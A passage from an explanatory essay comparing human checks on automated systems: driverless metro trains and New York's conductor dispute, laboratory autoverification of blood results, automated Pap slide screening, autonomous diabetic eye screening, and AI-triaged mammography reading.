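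Metro may save less on wages than the word "driverless" suggests. Lukert and Streetsblog USA both describe a plan in which the operator leaves the cab and becomes an attendant on the train, an arrangement classed as Grade 3. An attendant can help passengers more easily than an operator in a cab can, but still has to be paid. Metro says that full automation would cut its yearly operating costs, and some of that saving would presumably come from running trains closer together and from cheaper maintenance.

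The operators' union, Amalgamated Transit Union Local 689, calls the plan premature. Its spokesman, Benjamin Lynn, told Ryan that Metro should first deal with about $15 billion of repairs already identified, and that the union worries about jobs and riders' safety. The argument for doing repairs first is good, because bad maintenance caused Metro's deadliest crash, at Fort Totten. It is weaker as an argument for keeping operators, since the operator in that crash could not make up for the bad maintenance.

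### New York's second crew member

New York's dispute is about the conductor, who works the doors from a cab near the middle of the train. When the subway opened in 1904, each car needed a crew member at its end to work the doors by hand. In the 1920s, new controls let one person open and close all the doors, and by the 1930s every train ran with a driver and one conductor. This history comes from *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders*, a statement by the Effective Transit Alliance, an advocacy group that wants more frequent trains and opposes mandatory conductors.

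Machines have since taken over more of both jobs. Newer trains play recorded announcements in place of the ones conductors used to make. On lines with communications-based train control (CBTC), such as New York's L, the train can drive itself while the driver monitors it. This leaves the driver with much less to do, so the driver could also work the doors, as drivers on London's Victoria line have done since 1968.

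The MTA, which runs the New York subway, has used trains with a driver but no conductor on a small scale. According to the Effective Transit Alliance, these one-person trains began on the shuttle lines in 1997 and later spread to the G and M lines at weekends and late at night. In 2005 the MTA tried them on the L, with cameras along the platforms and screens that let the driver see every door. It soon brought the conductors back after the union objected.

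The Transport Workers Union's *Transportation Technology Newsletter* credits the union's success in keeping conductors on trains partly to "contract language negotiated decades ago". The contract, rather than an accident or a fault in the cameras, seems to have ended the trial on the L. The MTA has given a different reason for keeping both a driver and a conductor. Its cost report, quoted in Streetsblog New York City's *The Price Is Wrong*, said that riders and elected officials had consistently wanted both because New York's trains are much longer than most. Length does make it harder for one person to watch the doors, but the Effective Transit Alliance points out that Tokyo runs even longer and busier trains with one person.

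### From a contract to a law

A contract can change at the next negotiation, so the union also sought a law, as the rail unions did for freight crews. In 1995 legislators first introduced a bill to require conductors, but it stalled for thirty years. In June 2025 it passed the Assembly by 144 votes to 0 and the Senate by 57 to 2, according to Lassen (2025), *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*. It would have required a conductor on any train with more than two cars, including nearly all the trains that already ran without one.

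Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. She wrote in her message that one-person operation "is safe", as quoted in Streetsblog's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*. Dieterle observes in *Why Can’t New York Get Rid of 2-Person Subway Crews?* that the veto removed no conductors, because the contract still required them on most lines. It only kept the question open for future negotiations. John Samuelsen, the union's international president, told amNewYork's *Hochul vetos two person crews on NYC subways* that members had wanted the law so that the MTA couldn't cut crews in the next round.

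The sponsors returned in March 2026 with a narrower bill. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026) requires a conductor on every train except where one-person operation is already allowed. An amendment, which also appears in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the public authorities law* (2026), limits the exception to places where one-person operation is both permissible and in effect. Without the requirement that it be in effect, the MTA might have argued that it could extend one-person trains to any line where nothing prohibited them. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026), which several groups signed, overlooks the exception and describes the bill as requiring two people on every train.

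Both houses passed the bill in the first week of June 2026 (Stark-Miller 2026, *Subway staffing*), and it then needed Hochul's signature. In early October she had yet to act on more than half of the year's bills (King 2026, *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills*). Her first confirmed veto of the year came on 20 November, and by 23 November she had signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in a single batch (Clark 2026, *Full list*). As of early December, it is uncertain whether the conductor bill has become law.

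The contract is also unsettled, because the executive committee of the union's New York local rejected a tentative agreement with the MTA on 20 November. The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026) attributes the rejection mainly to tougher penalties for chronic absenteeism, so the vote was apparently not about conductors.

### How unusual two-person crews are

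During the debate over the 2025 bill, researchers at New York University compiled data on more than 400 transit lines around the world. The Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* reports that 6% of the lines had two operators and the rest had one or none. The lines were in 36 cities and included commuter railways as well as subways (Hoodline, 2025).

Six percent of 400 lines is about 24, roughly the number of subway services in New York. If the researchers counted those services separately, New York may account for much of the 6%. The Effective Transit Alliance names only two other systems that still use two-person crews, Toronto's subway and PATH, which connects New York with New Jersey.

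The dataset is strong evidence that one person can run a train on a busy metro, because so many cities do it every day, but weaker evidence that New York could remove its conductors immediately. Cities with one-person trains have often installed cameras or mirrors so that the driver can see the whole platform, and New York has many curved platforms where a driver could not see all the doors from the cab. The dataset also counts lines rather than trains, although Reinvent Albany's memo says that 94% of trains have one operator or none.

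### What the savings estimates measure

The three figures cited in this debate for the annual cost of conductors range from $10 million to more than $440 million, and they measure different changes.

According to Hochul's veto message, the 2025 bill would have added at most $10 million a year to the MTA's costs. Railway Supply's *Hochul vetoes two person subway crews mandate for NYC* explains that the contract already required two people on many trains. The bill would therefore have added workers only to one-person trains and future lines.

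The larger figures are for the opposite change, in which the MTA removes conductors from the trains that have them. Streetsblog New York City put the saving at $221 million a year when it reviewed the MTA's cost report. The Citizens Budget Commission, a group that monitors public spending, gives a figure of over $440 million, which Marron Institute's *Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* quotes from the New York Times. That figure assumes all trains move to one-person crews as conductors retire or shift to other jobs, so the full saving would take years to reach.

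The two larger estimates, $221 million and $440 million, still differ by a factor of two. If a conductor costs $130,000 a year with benefits, these sums would pay for about 1,700 and 3,400 conductors. The estimates therefore probably assume different numbers of job cuts, though wage increases between the two may explain part of the gap.

The 2026 bill would cost almost nothing at first, because it leaves existing one-person trains alone. Its main cost would be any savings the MTA could otherwise have won from the union. If the MTA had a one-in-five chance of winning those savings, the bill's expected cost would be $44 million to $88 million a year.

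### Evacuation and crime

The union's best argument is that if a train without a crew got stuck in a tunnel, passengers would have to evacuate themselves past the third rail. This live rail beside the track powers New York's trains and can kill anyone who touches it. In the Associated Press report that KSL carried, Samuelsen made this argument and called automation "a catastrophe waiting to happen."

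A train with one crew member has a less extreme version of the same problem. If it hits somebody, the driver must report it, make sure the power is off and climb down to look for the victim. Meanwhile, up to 1,750 passengers are sitting in the train's ten cars, and some may force the doors and climb out if nobody tells them what is going on. A subway worker named Thompson told News 12 that such an emergency takes one person to handle the incident and another to handle the passengers. This seems right, since better training or cab equipment wouldn't let one person do two jobs that have to happen at the same time in different places.

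The union can also point to emergencies in which conductors helped passengers. When a gunman set off smoke grenades and opened fire on an N train in 2022, conductors moved passengers onto other trains. On 11 September 2001, according to the Transport Workers Union, conductors ignored instructions to skip stops near the World Trade Center and picked up people trying to get away. A machine that followed its instructions would have left those people on the platform. But a driver alone could also have decided to stop, so this example supports having somebody on the train more than having two people.

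Conductors also watch the platform as the train leaves. Lashawn Murray, a conductor quoted in the union's newsletter, said that the driver's job is to move the train and that his own is to see that passengers board properly. The driver has time to watch passengers board if the train drives itself and cameras cover the platform, but a driver who still operates the train by hand has to turn from the doors to the track just as it starts to move.

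The claim that conductors deter crime is weaker. The Effective Transit Alliance points out that conductors on modern trains work in closed cabs and rarely meet passengers. They can call the police, but passengers on newer trains can also alert the driver with a button. The legislature's safety findings in the 2026 bill are careless. They put the average rush-hour load at over 10,000 passengers a train, while the Effective Transit Alliance calculates that the largest trains can hold about 2,400.

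New York has run some subway trains with one-person crews since 1997, and the Effective Transit Alliance says they have caused no safety problems. Nearly all of these trains are short or run at night and at weekends, so their record is a poor guide to how a full ten-car train would perform in the morning rush. The MTA could learn more by repeating the trial on the L, where it has already tested the cameras, and recording how long each incident takes to resolve with one crew member and with two.

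New York's subway carries about 1.2 billion riders a year, so its conductors cost roughly 18 to 37 cents a ride, which many riders might be willing to pay. But federal transport officials value preventing a death at a little over $13 million, so if saving lives were the conductors' only benefit, they would have to prevent roughly 16 to 33 deaths a year to be worth the money. The subway has had about ten killings a year in its worst recent years, so preventing murders alone could not justify the cost. Conductors also prevent injuries, shorten delays and reassure people, and one badly handled tunnel fire could kill more people than decades of crime.

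The main American evidence on the other side comes from Honolulu, where Skyline opened in 2023 as an elevated Grade 4 line with platform gates. Its project director, Vance Tsuda, said in the same Associated Press report that automation had not been involved in any crash or injury. He also argued that a fully automatic line is safer than one with a person in it, because a person is more likely to overlook an open door and send the train off. Tsuda is describing his own project, but his argument is reasonable, because people's attention fails at tasks like closing doors thousands of times a day when almost nothing ever goes wrong.

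Honolulu's three years without an accident on a short line can't rule out a rare disaster. Washington's trains ran automatically for almost twenty years before the death at Shady Grove, and for thirty-three before Fort Totten. Honolulu's passengers would evacuate onto an elevated structure in the open air, so the line's record is little evidence against Samuelsen's fear about tunnels. Line 1 in Paris is a better test because it is mostly underground and has carried hundreds of thousands of people a day without drivers since 2012.

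New York could not copy Paris quickly even if the union agreed. An MTA study found that platform doors could be installed at only about a quarter of the subway's 472 stations, and that this would cost about $7 billion. Many of the other stations have platforms that are too narrow, too weak at the edge, or used by trains whose doors are in different places.

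## Laboratory tests and cervical slides

Metros have kept a person on most trains long after the trains could drive themselves, but hospital laboratories have given up a comparable check on blood tests, apparently with much less argument. A specialist or technician used to look at every result before the patient's doctor saw it. In many laboratories, software now releases most results automatically, and people see only the ones it holds back. Laboratories call this **autoverification**, a form of exception review on a very large scale.

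In cervical screening, an American company won permission in 1998 for a machine to clear up to a quarter of Pap slides by itself, but later machines mostly pick out cells for a person to judge.

### How software decides to release a blood result

A person verifies a blood result by looking at it on a screen and deciding whether to believe it, given the state of the analyser, the quality of the sample and the patient's other results. Most of this judgement follows rules that a laboratory can write down. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) lists the rules at a 535-bed university hospital in Turkey whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. If a result fails any rule that applies to it, the software sends it to a specialist and identifies the rule.

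Potassium is a good example, because an abnormal level can stop the heart and a badly handled sample can easily give a false reading. Healthy adults have roughly 3.5 to 5.1 millimoles per litre. Suppose a patient's result is 4.6.

The quality-control rule checks the analyser. Staff regularly run control samples whose potassium levels they already know, and the software compares the readings with their usual spread. Under a typical rule, the software stops releasing potassium results for all patients if one control reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value, because a fault in the analyser would affect every result. The analyser also reports problems with single samples, such as a clot or traces of the previous patient's blood.

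Another rule checks that the result is within the range the instrument can measure accurately. If a result is too high, the laboratory dilutes the sample and measures it again. A potassium result of 4.6 is well within the range.

The sample-quality indices matter more for potassium than for most tests. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so a sample with many burst cells gives a falsely high reading. The analyser shines light through the sample to estimate how much red pigment has escaped from the cells, how yellow the sample is and how fatty it is. If the index for burst cells exceeds the limit for potassium, the software holds the result.

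The software uses two sets of value limits. Results beyond the outer limits could be dangerous, so the software holds them until staff have told the doctor. Results within the inner limits are ordinary enough to release without human review. For most chemistry tests, the Turkish laboratory set the inner limits a little wider than the normal range, and at first it did the same for potassium. While staff were still checking the software's decisions, they noticed that it kept approving results that had been shifted slightly by unstable voltage and changes in the water supply. The laboratory then narrowed potassium's limits to the normal range.

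The software also compares the result with the patient's last one, if there is one from the past 90 days. It holds the new result if the change exceeds

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

where RCV is the reference change value, CVa is the analyser's own variation and CVi is the natural variation within one person, all in percent. The √2 is there because both results vary. For potassium the limit is 14.4%. If the patient's last result was 4.2, a rise to 4.6 is about 10% and passes. If it was 3.9, the rise is 18% and the software holds the result, although both numbers are normal. Even a patient whose health hasn't changed will exceed the limit about one time in 20.

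Finally, the software checks for combinations of results that suggest a spoiled sample. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, an additive that stops clotting. It usually comes as a potassium salt and binds calcium and magnesium. If some gets into the wrong tube, the patient appears to have a dangerous level of potassium. The software therefore flags possible contamination when potassium is above 7 and calcium, magnesium or an enzyme called ALP is low. Potassium above 6 with very low glucose and few burst cells suggests that the sample stood too long, because living cells use up glucose and leak potassium. A potassium result of 4.6 fits neither pattern, so the software releases it.

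The specialist still has information that the software lacks. The Turkish hospital kept diagnoses out of the software for data security, so the software held back prostate test results that were too low to measure, even when the patient no longer had a prostate and such a result was good news. But the specialist can't catch every error either. If a nurse swaps the labels on two healthy patients' tubes, both sets of results will probably pass the software's checks and the specialist's.

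### How much the software releases

Most published systems release about three quarters of results. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers thyroid tests at a hospital in Beijing. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) covers clotting tests at a hospital in Shenyang. Two other studies applied rules to stored chemistry results. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses results from 20 Chinese hospitals, and *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) uses results from one Turkish hospital.

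| Study | Tests | Share released | Median turnaround, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çinpolat | Chemistry and hormones | 71% of tests, 21% of tubes | Routine: 80 and 68 minutes; emergency: 47 and 41 |
| Gao and colleagues | Thyroid | 75% of samples, later 78% | 122 and 89 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | Clotting | 79% of samples | 126 and 101 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Chemistry | 74% of reports | Not measured |
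| Ünlü Gül and colleagues | Chemistry | 77% to 85% of tests, depending on the value limits | Not measured |

The turnaround times compare one period with another, so other changes in the laboratories may have contributed to the improvement. The Shenyang figures are the most convincing, because Wang and colleagues also timed the step that the software took over. The median time from the end of the analysis to the release of the result fell from 41 minutes to 15, about the same reduction as for the whole process. In Çinpolat's hospital, the share of results that missed the laboratory's time targets fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%. Perhaps the late results were often the difficult ones, which still had to wait for a specialist.

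Çinpolat's two release rates, 71% of tests and 21% of tubes, describe the same software. The rate for tubes is lower because a tube counts as released only if every result from it passes, and this laboratory ran chemistry and hormone tests from the same tube. If each result independently had a 71% chance of passing, a tube with five tests would pass 18% of the time and a tube with ten only 3%. In practice, failures cluster because burst cells or a serious illness can push several results out of range at once. In Beijing, the five thyroid tests individually passed between 83% and 91% of the time. If failures were independent, 56% of samples would have passed all five, but 75% did.

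Even a healthy patient will often get an abnormal result if the doctor orders enough tests. Laboratories usually set a test's normal range to include 95% of healthy people. Çinpolat points out that a healthy patient who has 20 tests has about a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range.

The rate per test is the better measure of how many results reach doctors without the specialist seeing them. The rate per tube is a better guide to her workload, because she still had to deal with 79% of the tubes, though often for only one or two results. Using the 71% rate per test to describe her workload would therefore exaggerate how much of her time was saved.

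### How many errors get through

Lax rules can easily produce a high release rate, so it matters more how many released results are wrong. Çinpolat didn't measure this, but Gao and colleagues audited a sample of results during a five-day trial. The software passed 4,540 samples, and two senior technologists reviewed a random one in 30 of them, 151 in all. They found no errors.

With 151 clean samples, the technologists could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 3/151, or about 2%. A 2% rate would mean about 90 errors among the 4,540 samples, and about 860 among the 43,224 that the software passed in the following three months. The true rate is probably far lower, but the audit was too small to establish that. To establish a rate below one in 2,000, they would have needed about 6,000 clean samples.

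An audit's result also depends on what the auditors count as a mistake. During the same trial, Gao and colleagues sampled one in ten of the results the software had held back, a sample of about 137, and found none held needlessly. A later audit of 381 held results found 36 that were held needlessly, because some of the value limits were too tight. If the rate had been that high during the trial, the chance of finding none in 137 would have been about one in a million, so the auditors presumably applied a different standard the second time.

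Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check. For two months, a technologist and a senior specialist kept verifying every clotting sample while the software made its own decisions on a separate computer. In the first month the software passed 10,828 samples, and the reviewers would have stopped five, about one in 2,200. All five seemed to contain tiny clots that the analyser hadn't detected. The laboratory added rules for the pattern of results that such clots produce, and in the second month the reviewers found no errors among 11,257 passed samples. The old rate would have produced about five, so the new rules probably worked.

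An audit the size of Beijing's would have had only a 7% chance of finding one of those five clots. The alternative, reviewing everything permanently, would take a lot of staff time. At 30 seconds each, checking the first month's 10,828 passed samples would take about 90 hours, or 18 hours for each clot. The two months of full review were worthwhile mainly because the five errors had the same cause and the laboratory could write a rule against it.

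The first month's figures also show that exception review can work well. The software held 22% of the samples, including 858 of the 863 that the reviewers considered a problem. More than a quarter of the held samples were real problems, so the reviewers had good reason to stay alert.

Zhu and colleagues reported a much higher rate of disagreement. An expert panel reviewed 20,996 reports from the 20 hospitals and would have held 442 of the 15,511 that the software passed, or 2.8%. An older, stricter version of the software passed only 10,394 reports, and the panel would have held 203 of those, or 2.0%. The panel would have held nearly 5% of the additional reports that the newer version passed.

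But an expert's objection doesn't prove that a result is wrong. Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave the same 328 reports to seven reviewers, who included biochemists, trainee doctors and technicians. Each agreed with the software on 79% to 88% of the reports, but the most lenient reviewer held back 33 and the strictest held back 95. Some of what looks like vigilance is therefore just personal habit, whereas software applies the same standard whoever is on duty.

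### Keeping the rules honest

Rules can themselves contain mistakes. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how KingMed, a chain of Chinese laboratories, tests new rules. The software marks a new rule as unverified, and staff confirm that it does what its author intended. Staff then keep reviewing reports while the software counts how many it would have released correctly. The software may start releasing a type of report by itself only after that count reaches a set number, such as 3,000 or 5,000. If someone corrects a report that the software had approved and attributes the error to a faulty or missing rule, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops.

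In a trial of 833 rules, the laboratories deleted 51 because they didn't work properly. Most of the failures came from human mistakes, such as typing a capital letter where the rule needed a small one. If staff checked 3,000 reports and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is wrong, provided that they notice the errors.

Once the software releases reports by itself, staff no longer read them and have fewer chances to notice a bad rule. A Chinese standard therefore recommends retesting the software every year, for at least ten working days or on at least 5,000 reports. Jin and colleagues write that the software has issued more than 3.5 million reports without a clinical complaint. This doesn't rule out small errors, because a doctor who receives a slightly wrong but plausible number has no reason to complain.

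None of these studies describes staff fighting to keep the old check. Several report too few specialists and too many results, so the specialists had other work to do. The specialists also wrote the rules themselves. A metro conductor is in a weaker position when the train doors start to close automatically.

### AutoPap and the slides nobody looked at

A Pap test looks for cells that could turn into cervical cancer. A doctor or nurse brushes cells from the cervix, and the laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope. A slide may hold tens of thousands of cells, and more than nine in ten slides are normal, so this is the kind of search in which people miss rare targets. The technician's reading is the test itself, whereas the person who verifies a potassium result only checks a measurement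 a machine has already made.

The AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, was first used to recheck slides that technicians had called negative. NeoPath then asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the machine to screen slides before technicians did. Medtech Insight's *In Brief* reports that an advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996 and that NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

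The FDA approved the new use that year. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which the AutoPap missed fewer abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms than existing practice. The machine estimated how likely each slide was to be abnormal and set aside up to 25% as normal, and technicians read the rest.

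PubAnnotation reproduces the wording of a later version of the approval. Under that version, the machine also picks at least 15% of slides for a second human reading, and laboratories may not use the machine on slides they consider high risk. People would therefore still do at least 750 first readings and 150 second readings for every 1,000 slides.

### The Manchester trial

The AutoPap later became the FocalPoint, sold by Becton Dickinson. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested it in a British trial with samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester. The trial also tested a newer kind of machine, which finds the places on a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells and moves a microscope to them for a technician to judge. Becton Dickinson made one version and Hologic made the other, the ThinPrep Imaging System. The laboratory read 48,271 of the samples both by hand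 and with one of these machines, and the worse result decided the woman's treatment.

Technicians using the machines read 60% to 80% more slides a day but found 8% fewer of the precancers that needed treatment. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the technician abnormal cells but she hadn't recognised them. She may have misjudged the cells because she saw them out of context or trusted the machine's selection too much. The technicians also found the work more monotonous than reading by hand.

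The FocalPoint did better when no person reviewed the slides. It marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review, and those slides contained only 3.1% of the precancers found. Among routine screening samples, the share was below 1%. People reading by hand missed about 7% of the known precancers in the part of the trial where the laboratory read each slide twice, though they read every slide, not just the easiest fifth. The machine's and the readers' figures are both too low, because they include only the precancers that were eventually found in the trial.

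Kitchener and colleagues therefore recommended against the machines that assisted a technician, but called the unattended mode very reliable and thought it could save staff time. In July 2011, LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* reported that the National Health Service's screening programme had approved this mode.

### Machines that choose cells for a person

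Even so, keeping a technician at every slide became the usual design. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* credits this kind of machine with reducing fatigue and making the job more satisfying, though the Manchester technicians thought otherwise. There is also some evidence that it finds more disease. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging* (Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues, 2020), a researcher read 1,500 archived slides both manually and with the ThinPrep system, and found 20% more high-grade abnormalities with ThinPrep. High-grade slides are so rare that this probably amounts to a handful of cases, and the Manchester trial was over 30 times larger.

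Hologic's newer Genius system photographs the whole slide, and an image-recognition program picks out 30 cells or clusters to show in an on-screen gallery. The technician can call up more images or view the whole slide. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* states that the technician must review the entire gallery for every slide before giving a result.

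In the study behind that decision, teams at four laboratories read 1,994 slides by hand and, at least two weeks later, with Genius. With Genius, they found 82% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers, compared with 74% by hand, but they also raised more false alarms. Results varied widely between laboratories. The share found rose from 54% by hand to 84% with Genius at one laboratory, but fell from 87% to 77% at another. More than a third of the study's slides were abnormal, so the readers may have been more alert than in ordinary screening.

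FDA staff found that the 12 technicians' median reading times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a slide, and that the slower technicians were no more accurate. American law limits a technician to 100 slides read by hand in a working day of at least eight hours. A Genius case counts as half a slide, so a technician may read 200 in a day, which allows an average of 144 seconds each over eight hours.

It is less clear that a person needs to look at the slides that good software classifies as normal. *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* describes a randomised trial of software alone, doctors alone, and doctors using the software. Doctors using the software were more accurate than the software alone but found about the same share of abnormal slides. They improved accuracy by dismissing false alarms, which they could do equally well if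 they saw only the slides that the software flagged.

*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a Chinese study of 700,000 women, also suggests that most slides the software classifies as normal could skip human reading. Technicians agreed with more than 99% of these classifications. But because nearly all slides are normal, they would also agree with more than 90% if a machine chose which slides to clear at random. Automation bias may have raised the agreement rate further if the technicians knew what the software had decided.

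### Why unattended slide reading did not spread

The best-documented obstacle to letting the FocalPoint clear slides is that it saved so little money. In Kitchener and colleagues' cost figures for the Manchester trial, it cut the staff cost from £2.63 to £1.39 a slide. But preparing the slide and running it through the machine cost 96p more than ordinary preparation, so the total fell by only 28p, from £5.29 to £5.01.

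Adding a quick human look at the cleared slides brought the total back up to £5.18, using up 17p of the 28p saved per slide. The cost table shows no additional precancers found by this look, so a laboratory nervous about unseen slides would have paid the 17p for reassurance.

Reading every slide by hand also found more precancers. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that it would be the better choice if the health service was willing to pay £2,500 for each additional precancer found, which many people would think a reasonable price.

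The American approval also had documented limits. A laboratory had to buy the machine, have technicians read at least three quarters of the slides, and keep high-risk slides separate. The law on workloads probably didn't hold back unattended reading. A slide that nobody reads presumably doesn't count towards a technician's daily limit, which is even better for the laboratory than counting as half.

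Other explanations are conjecture. A laboratory that misses a cancer may find it easier to defend itself in court if a trained person looked at the slide, even though people miss cancers regularly. Insurers may have paid less for a slide that no person had read. Equipment may also have mattered, because the two main brands of slide each had their own imaging machine, and only Becton Dickinson's could clear slides by itself. A laboratory that used Hologic's slides would presumably have had to change its whole method of preparation to switch.

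Speed gave laboratories less reason to switch with cervical slides than with blood tests. Ten minutes can matter to an emergency doctor waiting for a potassium result, but a woman waiting for a routine screening letter won't notice them. Laboratories also find it harder to learn that a slide-reading machine is safe, because a missed precancer can go unnoticed for years, whereas a false potassium result may look wrong as soon as the hospital repeats the test.

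In England, a different test, for the human papillomavirus (HPV), probably mattered most. The virus causes nearly all cervical cancers, and when LabMedica reported the FocalPoint's approval in July 2011, the screening programme was planning to introduce HPV testing that September. At first laboratories used the test to decide what to do about mildly abnormal slides. By the end of 2019 they were testing every sample for the virus first and examining cells only if they found it. Most samples don't contain the virus, so laboratories no longer make most of the normal slides that a FocalPoint could have cleared. A machine performs the HPV test, and KingMed's autoverification software already includes rules for HPV results.

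## Medical images read by software

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, mostly use software to assist a person, as cervical laboratories do. By the end of 2025, the FDA's list of medical devices that use AI had 1,430 entries, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). Nearly all of these products help a doctor, for example by marking a suspicious spot or moving an urgent scan up the queue. The first product to give a diagnosis without a doctor was for photographs of the eye, and most of its users are clinics with no eye doctor.

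### Eye photographs in American clinics

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. People with diabetes should therefore have regular eye exams, but fewer than half of American patients have them as often as recommended.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised a system called IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy in adults not previously diagnosed with it. A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One program checks that the pictures are clear enough and, if they aren't, prompts the staff member to retake them. Another looks for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. According to *Determinants for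 scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the result goes straight into the patient's electronic record, and no specialist has to interpret the pictures.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system, which is made by a company Abràmoff founded, on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The clinics' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took a larger set, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. Among the 819 patients with both results, the system flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.2% after statistical adjustment) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (90.7% after adjustment).

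Of the 581 patients whom the system cleared, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. The share should be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers recruited extra patients who were likely to be ill. The system did better on the most serious cases, flagging 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger. Still, it missed the disease often enough to justify a human check.

The software should be compared with what would otherwise happen to these patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye doctors, examining patients in the usual way, caught between 33% and 73% of such disease. If 100 patients have it, half of them go for an examination, and the doctors catch 73% of the cases they see, they find about 37. If a clinic photographs all 100 during visits they were making anyway, the software flags about 87. Those patients still have to see a specialist, but even if only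 half of them go, 43 or 44 reach treatment. Most clinics had nobody to read the photographs, so using the software there did not mean replacing a careful reader, for which an 87% detection rate would be a poor reason.

Unlike an eye doctor, the system looks only for diabetic eye disease, so in the trial it didn't flag six patients with a sign of possible glaucoma or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. A patient who takes a clear result to mean that her eyes are healthy could end up worse off than one who knows she hasn't had her eyes examined.

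Liability was settled by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of such systems, reports that the manufacturer assumes liability instead of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The arrangement makes sense here because a family doctor who can't judge a retinal photograph could hardly accept liability for the result.

Payment took longer, and American clinics have had a billing code for retinal photographs that software interprets on the spot only since 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays roughly $40 to $50 each time. A clinic that photographed 300 patients a year would take in about $13,500, which would have to cover the camera, the software and the staff's time. The photographs can also be fiddly to take. In the trial, only 65% of patients got usable pictures at the first attempt, and 24% needed drops to widen their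 pupils.

The manufacturer counts more than 1,000 American clinics as users, according to the same review. More than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, so if each clinic photographed 1,000 patients a year, which seems generous, the system would reach about 3% of them. The FDA cleared a competitor called EyeArt in 2020. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report on three studies of another competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for its maker. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a test by LumineticsCore's manufacturer of a version with a cheaper handheld camera. Cheaper equipment may well spread the technology more than a small gain in accuracy would.

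### One radiologist or two

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a meeting settles it. About 97% of mammograms are normal, and many countries are short of radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with a program called Transpara. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of images meant to fall at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9,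 and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7% of the total.

The radiologists could see the software's score from the start, but they were supposed to finish their own reading before turning on its marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Images from 368 women, which the software failed to score, went to ordinary double reading.

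| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The extra cancers were not necessarily all worth finding, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and treating those does only harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests earlier detection, but 23 were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and some of those may have needed no treatment.

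A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, because these are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with results compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

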